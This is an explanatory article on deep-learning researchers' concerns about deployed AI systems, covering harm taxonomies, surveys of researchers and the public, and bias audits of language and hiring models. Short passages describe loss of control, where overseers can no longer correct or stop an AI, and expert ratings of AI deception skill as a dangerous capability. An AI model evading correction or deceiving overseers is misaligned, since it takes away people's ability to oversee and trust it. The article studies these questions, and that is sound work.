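# What deep-learning researchers worry about in deployed AI systems

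## Deep learning, deployed systems and the kinds of harm

Deep learning builds artificial intelligence (AI) by training neural networks, programs with many layers of simple calculating units, on large amounts of data. Nearly all leading AI systems depend on it, including chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. More than a billion people now use AI, and many researchers who build and study neural networks worry about the effects this already has: models that treat some groups of people worse than others, false answers, fraud and other crime, people trusting the systems too much, and effects on jobs. The media and policymakers often pay more attention to a different worry, superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

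### How a neural network learns

In ordinary software, people write the rules. If a bank's program turns down every applicant below a certain income, a programmer typed in that income, and anyone who reads the code can find it. A neural network's code contains no such rule. Each unit in the network takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Training sets these weights, which determine what the network does, and a large network has billions of them.

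In rough outline, a developer trains a network by giving it an example with a known answer, such as a sentence without its last word, and the network produces a guess. A training algorithm scores the error, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For a large model, this process covers billions or trillions of examples. Developers don't specify which features the network should detect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first layers of an image model may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

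Developers of general-purpose models call this stage pre-training and follow it with post-training. They may train the model further on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward can come from human raters, who mark the answers they prefer, or from an automatic check where a right answer exists, as in mathematics. All of this training steers the model's behaviour without anyone writing that behaviour down.

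Developers find out what a model does largely by trying it. Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood. A network will pick up any pattern in the data that lowers its error, including patterns its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

### What deployment adds

A deployed system is a model in use outside the laboratory, together with the software, permissions and people around it. The model alone is little more than a file of weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications.

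Some of the harms that researchers worry about come from these surroundings more than from the weights. Users make requests that no tester tried. Tools and permissions turn a model's words into actions. If a model has access to a mailbox and a payment card, a mistake that would have been one wrong sentence in a chat can become a purchase. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Bengio and colleagues see a heightened risk in agents because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

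A deployed model can also do harm on a larger scale than a person can. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants he or she sees, whereas a model with the same bias affects every applicant at every firm that uses it. Often one company builds a product on a model that another company trained, so perhaps nobody at either company knows much about both the training and the use. A developer can correct or withdraw a system that it runs itself, but it cannot recall a model once it has released the weights for download.

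Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which a system's performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world, partly because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

### Harm, risk and concern

Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to rank new applicants. Managers passed over many qualified women in those years, so the model learns to rank women lower, and a woman who deserved an interview does not get one. This is a harm, meaning damage to something people value, here her livelihood and her right to equal treatment. Before the employer starts using the system, there is only a risk, a possible harm that people judge by how likely and how severe it is. A concern is a worry that a person has, such as a researcher's worry about hiring models. It may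 be sound before anyone has come to harm, and it may linger after the employer has fixed the model.

What counts as a harm depends on what one thinks people value. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, takes a broad view that includes threats to livelihoods, markets and democracies as well as to health and the environment. A definition limited to injury and financial loss would leave out much of what researchers say worries them.

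The risks that people worry about can differ considerably from the harms that are recorded. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers mention in model cards (the documents that describe a model and its uses), the risks in a repository of research maintained at MIT, and the harms in a database of AI incidents. Malicious uses make up over 22% of the recorded harms, but 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers'. Overreliance and loss of human agency make up 7% of the researchers' risks, but 2% of the recorded harms and 0.6% of the developers' risks.

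Incident databases can miss overreliance because they collect only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and a person who gradually stops checking a chatbot's answers seldom makes the news. The percentages also count trivial and ruinous incidents equally. For both reasons, they don't show that researchers exaggerate overreliance.

### The three kinds of harm in the NeurIPS checklist

Researchers have a standard way to sort harms, and it comes from their own publishing rules. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences for machine learning, introduced statements of broader impact and an ethics review for papers in 2020. A year later NeurIPS (2021) built on those statements, and on an earlier checklist about reproducing results, to create a single checklist that authors fill in with their paper. In its guidelines NeurIPS tells authors to consider three possibilities:

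- harm from correct use, when people use the technology as intended and it functions correctly;
- harm from error, when people use it as intended and it gives incorrect results;
- harm from misuse, whether intentional or unintentional.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-processing conferences, gives authors the same division and asks them to consider benefits as well as harms.

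The checklist provides terms for describing harms, but it is poor evidence of how worried researchers are. Authors may answer that the question does not apply, and NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational work with no particular application. For example, a paper on a faster general method of training networks need not mention deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), though a paper that improves image generators should. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict the time until an event, using data that included clinical records. They answered "N/A" because they saw no direct link to potential harms. That answer is reasonable for a comparison of methods, but a hospital that deployed one of the models would have to reconsider the question.

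The main worries about deployed systems fit into the division as follows, with the hiring system as the example.

| Worry | Meaning | Kind of harm | In a hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | AI does work that people did for pay | Correct use | The ranking is so good that the employer dismisses its recruiters |
| Reliability | How consistently a system gives correct and safe results across repeated tries, changed wording and new conditions | Error, when reliability is low | An applicant's rank changes with the layout of the CV |
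| Bias | A systematic difference in how a model treats or depicts groups that the task cannot justify | Correct use or error | Equally qualified women rank lower |
| Overreliance | Trusting or depending on a system more than its performance warrants | Usually error, plus a person who misses it | Recruiters stop reading applications |
| Misuse | Deliberate use of AI to do harm | Misuse | A fraudster uses AI to pose as an applicant and steal company data |

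Bias is the hardest harm to place in this scheme, because its category depends on what the employer intended. If the aim was to predict whom the managers would have hired, a model that ranks women lower can be accurate, and the harm comes from correct use. If the aim was to find the people who would do the work best, the same ranking from the same model is an error. An engineer can reduce an error by making the model more accurate, but that doesn't help when the model is accurately reproducing an unfair practice.

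Overreliance is nearly as hard to classify. Usually, a system makes an error and a person accepts it. But a recruiter who relies on a good ranking system for five years may lose the ability to judge applications, even if the system makes no errors. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Someone who treats a general chatbot as a doctor is arguably using it for a purpose it isn't suited to, which NeurIPS would count as unintentional misuse.

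That last case shows that the word "misuse" is ambiguous. NeurIPS uses it for both deliberate harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice, and inappropriate use, where a person means no harm but applies AI to a task it does not suit. O'Donovan and colleagues call deliberate harm "malicious use" and keep "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, though many readers would assume the reverse. In the table, as in most writing on AI safety, "misuse" means deliberate harm.

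The division is imperfect but useful, because technical progress affects the three kinds of harm differently. Better models make fewer errors on a given task, but they also replace more workers and make more convincing fakes, since job loss and fraud both depend on the system working well. Even the harm from errors may not fall, because people give a system more serious tasks as it improves.

### The International AI Safety Report and superintelligence

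Bengio and colleagues, whose review drew on more than 100 experts, sort risks by a slightly different principle. Malicious use covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. They warn that the groups overlap and do not include every risk.

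The categories match those of NeurIPS closely for misuse and error, but less closely for the rest. A translator who loses work to an accurate system is harmed by correct use, but the loss is systemic only when it happens across the occupation. Overreliance, which seems to belong with error in the NeurIPS scheme, is listed here among the risks to autonomy.

The 2026 edition has no chapters on bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Its scope is narrower, limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission of bias doesn't imply a judgment about how much harm biased systems do.

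Loss of control, by contrast, has a chapter, next to the one on unreliable answers. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Superintelligence usually comes up here, because if a system could outthink its overseers at almost everything, they might be unable to correct it when its goals went wrong. Many who fear this speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence and existential risk are separate ideas, since people could cause an existential catastrophe by using AI to build a weapon, with no superintelligence involved, and a superintelligence might do no harm. Writers often call existential risks "long-term" and the harms of deployed systems "near-term", though researchers dispute both labels.

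### Who the researchers are, and what counts as evidence

A deep-learning researcher is someone whose research involves building or studying neural networks. No register of such people exists, so each survey samples a proxy group. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted people who had written papers in four categories of an online repository: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. This group also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who had recently published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS. Neither survey checked whether its respondents worked on neural networks, but most current AI research involves them, so "AI researchers" in a survey are a fair approximation of deep-learning researchers.

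Surveys of this kind can show how many researchers worry about harms such as bias, but not how biased hiring models are.

That requires measurement studies, which test models or observe their effects. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give varied answers to open-ended requests. It collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 requests, then converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning to calculate how similar any two were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 of them wrote a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

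The paper raises the concern that people who keep reading such answers will come to think alike. Its experiment measured the answers but not their effect on anyone's thinking, so this remains a hypothesis. Research on deployed AI commonly has this kind of gap between what a study measured and the harm that prompted it.

Expert assessments fill some of the gaps with judgement. Some review published research, as Bengio and colleagues do, though their evidence ends before December 2025 and so already understates what AI can do. Others poll experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read those of their peers and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks by severity and likelihood. Two risks tied for the highest average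 severity, at 3.49 out of 5: "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, and competition between AI developers or states. But the experts thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, giving them a 21.5% chance against 16.6% for competition.

A catastrophe in that poll meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The panel also included people from well outside neural-network research. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe and caution against reading them as real-world frequencies.

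## What researchers name when asked what worries them

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest survey of AI researchers' worries, in which more than 3,700 people answered in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan's team presents that figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy, and most researchers did put other worries first. But the 3% is a poor measure of how many researchers worry about superintelligence at all, and by the same measure worry about bias looks almost as rare.

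### How the UCL team ran its survey

The team drew its sample from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It compiled a list of 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. It then emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors and sent two reminders. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team offered no payment.

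Of the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed the 4,260 completed questionnaires from people who had given consent. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the share of invited authors who started the questionnaire. About 5% finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis.

In the final sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The questionnaire was only in English, so Chinese researchers are probably underrepresented. The sample probably also included few people who train the leading commercial models, since only 23% worked in industry or government.

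### What the researchers wrote

The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found the results unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through 10% of them and came up with 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer.

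| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm, for example by criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misjudging what AI is |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results |
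| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
| Performance | 4.0% | Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other failures |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few companies or people controlling AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

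Researchers' worries varied. The largest group of answers, nearly 25%, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Fewer researchers blamed the technology or the companies behind it; 3.8% wrote about the difficulty of explaining what models do, and 3.2% about the profit motive.

Malicious use and misuse are hard to tell apart. The team coded one answer, that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", as misuse, though it sounds more like a worry about criminals. Karanam, the team's main coder, read thousands of these answers and notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular case. It is therefore often unclear whom they had in mind or whether they meant deliberate harm. It is safer to combine the two codes and say that up to a fifth of researchers worried most about people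 using AI badly, whether or not on purpose.

Some of the codes have little to do with harm from deployed systems. A researcher who complains about hype may think that AI does too little, and the code for regulation (4.0%) includes both people who fear too many rules and people who fear too few. Another 1.0% worried that progress would stall. So some researchers wrote about neither existential risk nor a present harm.

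### Differences between groups of researchers

Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men. O'Donovan's team also asked respondents whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term or giving a date. AGI roughly means a system that matches or beats people at most tasks. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

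Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). This is what one would expect, since people who doubt that AGI will arrive have less reason to fear it and more reason to be annoyed by the excitement about it. It's harder to explain why those who thought AGI inevitable also named privacy more often (5% against 2%). They were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, 29% held that view and about 40% rejected it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

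Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Almost no company researchers named environmental damage, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Karanam found that the same share of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk.

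With about 50 codes and five ways of dividing the respondents, about 250 comparisons were possible, but the team ran only some of them. If it had run them all, about a dozen would have passed its threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. The differences on privacy, hype in companies and the environment are so strong that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the small gap on jobs is less reliable.

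### Researchers and the British public

The UCL questionnaire also repeated questions from 2023 surveys of the British public. One let respondents tick as many items as they liked from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. According to Tech Brew, the researchers most often chose misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The public had the same top three. The researchers' fourth choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service.

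Researchers and the public disagreed far more about the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, while 36% of the public doubted it would have one. Researchers were also less insistent, on average, that an AI system should be able to explain its decisions.

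These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from all over the world and answered about a year later than the public, but the team found that researchers based in the UK did not differ much from the rest. Both groups also chose from a list written by someone else. Their shared top three shows that they rank those items alike, but a researcher and a member of the public who both tick "cybercrime" may have quite different things in mind.

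### Training data, responsibility and the power of industry

Only one in four researchers thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies either to get the creator's permission or to let creators opt out. Support for requiring explicit permission was similar among researchers in industry (43%) and academia (47%). Among the British public, 37% wanted explicit permission, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, about half of researchers and half of the public wanted explicit permission.

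Two thirds of researchers would hold the makers of AI systems responsible for what those systems do, although in the free-text answers researchers put most of the blame on users. O'Donovan and colleagues see some signs of a division of moral labour, where scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses, but they also point out that many researchers don't regard the technology as neutral. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report on the survey, found that the public and researchers have different views on who is responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely, and that researchers want the public involved once the technology exists, not when researchers and companies are deciding what to build.

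A majority said the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, but the questionnaire didn't define the term. If they meant that companies should release the weights, that preference conflicts with the most common worry on the list, because criminals could download the weights too. The published results don't show how many people had that worry and also wanted open-source models.

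### How much the 3% can show

An answer could carry several codes, so the published shares add up to about 137%. A fear of losing control of a superintelligence might have been coded as existential risk (3.4%), but also as "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). If no answer carried more than one of these five codes, together they would cover 12% of answers, or nearly 450 people, compared with about 125 for existential risk alone.

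The true number is probably lower than 12%. Some answers must have carried two of the codes, though perhaps not many, since the shares for the four codes about use add up to 26.8% and nearly 25% of answers carried at least one of them. A bigger problem is that some answers under these codes had no clear connection to superintelligence. The team's example for "alignment and control" is about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions without knowing that its aims match ours, which could describe a bank's loan model today. Its example for "advanced AI" only calls AGI the most interesting issue.

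Even with the 12% figure, nearly nine in ten answers were about something else, so the main finding still holds. Karanam concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group wrote about control or alignment. Karanam takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond Silicon Valley.

A more serious limit is that the question asks for one worry, so people leave out everything that worries them slightly less. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and is certain to help fraudsters this year might well write only "fraud". The effect is large for misinformation, which 77% of the researchers ticked in the list but only 8.8% wrote about.

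Similarly, only 4.5% of researchers named bias, about 40 more people than the 3.4% who named existential risk. Nobody concludes from this that researchers hardly care about bias, so the similar figure for existential risk doesn't show that they are unconcerned about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from an essay that opposes treating AI as a potential superintelligence. The free-text answers are not enough to support this inference. A person can worry about deepfakes now and still expect AGI in thirty years, and half of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable.

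Two further weaknesses affect all the shares. Over 95% of the invited authors are missing from the data, and nobody knows whether they share the respondents' worries, though the team expects some self-selection. Sampling error for the 3.4% is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The coding also rested on judgement, as Karanam acknowledges, and the paper gives no figure for how often two coders would have given an answer the same code.

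### The Pew survey of experts

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked about each worry separately in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, and 5,410 US adults in August. The experts had spoken or published at one of 21 conferences, which included NeurIPS but also business events such as a summit on AI in finance, so the group was not limited to researchers. The response rate was 12%, with a $25 gift card offered for taking part.

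Pew's respondents rated their concern about seven things. For each, the table compares the share who were extremely or very concerned with the share of UCL researchers who named roughly the same worry unprompted. Some Pew figures are sums of rounded numbers, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Worry | UCL researchers who named it | US experts highly concerned | US public highly concerned |
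|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 8.8% | 70% | 66% |
| Impersonation | 0.9% (coded as fraud) | 65% | 78% |
| Misuse of personal information | 4.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions | 4.5% | 55% | 55% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 5.4% | 52% | 58% |
| Less connection between people | No separate code | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 7.1% | 25% | 56% |

More UCL researchers named jobs than bias, but more than twice as many of Pew's experts were highly concerned about bias as about jobs. The samples differ, which may explain some of this. It's also quite possible that a minority of researchers fear mass unemployment more than anything else while most aren't very worried about it, and that many are worried about bias but don't rank it first. An open question shows what people worry about most, while a rating scale shows how many people are worried about each issue.

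The ratings also have a weakness, because a respondent can be "very concerned" about all seven items without having to choose among them, and probably feels some pressure to be. They also miss any worry that Pew left off the list, such as loss of control.

In a separate question, McClain and colleagues asked how likely AI is to cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among the experts, 20% said extremely or very likely, 30% somewhat likely, and 46% not too likely or not at all likely. Among the public, 35% said extremely or very likely. The question didn't specify a cause. Respondents might have been thinking of autonomous weapons, a pandemic designed with AI, or a system that escapes control, so the 20% doesn't measure how many experts fear superintelligence.

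Pew's results support UCL's on gender. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information. Only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 63% of the men. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in the private sector. Of all the experts, 56% were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

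### Bao's survey of scientists

Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,352 scientists at US institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Fewer than half worked in computer science, and many came from engineering or medicine. Bao reports a response rate of 8%, counting only people who completed at least 80% of the questions. The fair comparison is therefore with UCL's 5%, although O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 8% as in line with their own response rate.

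The scientists rated how likely AI was to bring each of five benefits and five harms, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). They rated AI giving some people too much power as the most likely harm (an average of 5.2), followed by displacing workers (5.0), threatening personal liberties (4.6) and worsening inequality (4.5). A sample of the US public had answered the same questions in 2020, and its averages were within 0.3 points of the scientists' on every harm. The public was much less hopeful about the benefits. For example, the public averaged 4.0 on improving people's health and the scientists 5.3.

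Three surveys in two countries all suggest that researchers see many of the same dangers as the public but expect more good to come of AI. The exceptions in Pew's survey are job loss and human connection, which worry the public much more.

Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, was ambivalent and expected both large benefits and large harms. Asking researchers only about the one worst thing can't reveal this mix of worry and enthusiasm. A sceptical group, which saw high risks and fewer benefits, made up 21%. Its members were the most politically liberal and the most concerned that AI would worsen discrimination.

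The sizes of the smaller groups depend on the analysis. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, a 2025 article on the survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard still puts the ambivalent group at 41% but lowers the share of sceptics to 9.5%. The estimate for the ambivalent group therefore looks more reliable than the one for sceptics.

Bao asked scientists how likely they thought various outcomes were, not whether the outcomes worried them. A scientist can be sure that AI will replace some workers and think this a good thing. The list of outcomes also omitted fraud, false answers and extinction. The scientists answered in March and April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

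### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. It received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students (AAAI, 2025). According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly.

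These figures don't show that AI researchers are unworried about superintelligence. The first is a forecast about one method, made in early 2025 or before, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The second comes from a choice between two options, and somebody terrified of superintelligence would also pick the acceptable balance of risks. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% took the questions on reasoning, for example, so the answers on AGI may come from well under 475 people.

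The report's chapter on factuality and trustworthiness calls the subject the largest topic in AI research and says that most scientists doubt the problems will be solved soon. Yet in the UCL survey, only 4.0% named performance as their main worry. Researchers may well work on unreliability without considering it AI's greatest danger, perhaps because they see it as a technical fault that someone will eventually fix.

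### Evidence since 2024

The UCL researchers wrote their answers in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) arrived and before agents could do much useful work unsupervised. Few of them would have seen an AI system make a serious mistake while acting alone. Their answers can't show whether agents have since made them more worried about control, security or their own jobs.

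Newer evidence comes from smaller and different groups. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose three of 24 risks in late 2025, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models. Most saw serious risks in AI that automates AI research. In 18 interviews, people said it would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 they feared that development would outpace human ability to understand or control it. The loss of jobs or human relevance came up in only six.

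Those interviews were about automated research, so they can't show how many researchers would raise the subject unprompted. They do include people from the companies building the most capable systems, and the UCL survey probably reached few of them. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could come to improve itself.

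## Bias in the decisions and outputs of deployed models

Many people who study AI worry about bias, and women were more worried than men in both the UCL and Pew surveys. Researchers can test for bias fairly easily by changing one detail about a person, such as the name, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

The results of such tests are more mixed now than they were in 2023. Most newer language models no longer mark down job applicants for having a Black or female name, and many slightly favour them. But models that favour Black names still penalise people for writing in a dialect associated with Black Americans, and adding a few lines to a prompt can create a new bias.

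### How bias enters a system

The best-known source of bias is the training data. A model trained on human writing picks up the writers' prejudices, and it learns less about people who seldom appear in the data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because the filters that clean the data remove it disproportionately. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the classic demonstration of unequal performance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

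A developer can also introduce bias by choosing the wrong thing to predict. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used algorithm that was meant to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, so the algorithm selected far fewer Black patients than needed the care. Predicting costs more accurately would not have removed this disparity.

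Human feedback can add bias after pre-training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, reward models are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often score them lower, which steers the main model towards standard English. Feedback can also reduce bias, or reverse it, when raters give prejudiced answers lower ratings.

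Some bias comes from the way people use a model. If police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because a model predicts crime there, they will make more arrests, and those arrests go into the data for the next prediction. Baumann points out that this loop can continue whatever the true crime rate is.

### Errors, outcomes and stereotypes

When people call a system biased, they may mean that it makes more errors about one group, as the programs tested in *Gender Shades* did. They may mean that one group gets worse outcomes, such as fewer interviews, whether or not it makes errors. Or they may mean that it describes groups in stereotyped ways, even if it makes no decisions about people.

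An unequal outcome doesn't prove bias. A hospital hiring nurses will probably interview more women than men, because more women have trained as nurses. The hospital would be biased if it treated equally qualified men and women differently.

Language models can stereotype people in subtle ways. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short biographies that differed only in the person's first name. Seventeen of the models were more likely to call people with Asian names intelligent, and 18 were less likely to call them confident. The average differences were only about four percentage points, and few were statistically significant within a single model. One such answer does little harm, but people now use language models to label huge collections of text, and the stereotypes could end up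 in whatever they build from those labels.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Researchers have several ways to check whether it treats two groups fairly:

- demographic parity: the model flags the same share of each group;
- equal error rates: in each group, the model wrongly flags the same share of the people who would not reoffend (the false-positive rate) and catches the same share of those who would (the detection rate);
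- predictive parity: a flag is correct equally often in each group (the precision).

These measures conflict when the groups differ in their base rate, which here is the share of people who go on to reoffend. Take two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
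| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |

The precision and the detection rate are the same for both groups, but the model wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in group A and only 5% of those in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the base rate, then

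false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate.

Suppose a model flags dangerous people for judges. In both group A and group B, it catches 80% of the dangerous people, and 80% of its flags are correct. If half of group A is dangerous but only 20 of the 100 people in group B are, the model wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in group A and 5% in group B. An engineer could loosen the model for group B until it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless people there too, but then it would raise 16 false alarms alongside its 16 correct flags. Its precision in group B would fall to 50%, and a judge could no longer read a flag the same way for both groups.

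*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) proves a similar result for models that give scores instead of flags. A model is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their group. A calibrated model can give reoffenders the same average score in both groups, and also give non-reoffenders the same average score in both groups, only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the model's predictions are perfect.

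Both results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

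The mathematical argument starts from those base rates, but they may themselves be biased. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. Which measure matters most is also not a mathematical question. False positives are especially serious when a flag can lead to jail, but false negatives are the greater concern when it leads to help, such as a place on a support programme.

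### Résumés with swapped names

Base rates are irrelevant when two applicants are identical except for their names. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending fictitious applications and counting the replies. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to large US employers, who contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

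Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design with 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and had it decide whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, offered interviews to applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, almost exactly the human gap. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the others showed little or no difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

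GPT-3.5 is the only model in the comparison from 2023, so the apparent change over time could partly be a peculiarity of that model. Earlier audits didn't all agree either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises one in which Black women got the least favourable advice and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which models preferred White female-sounding names.

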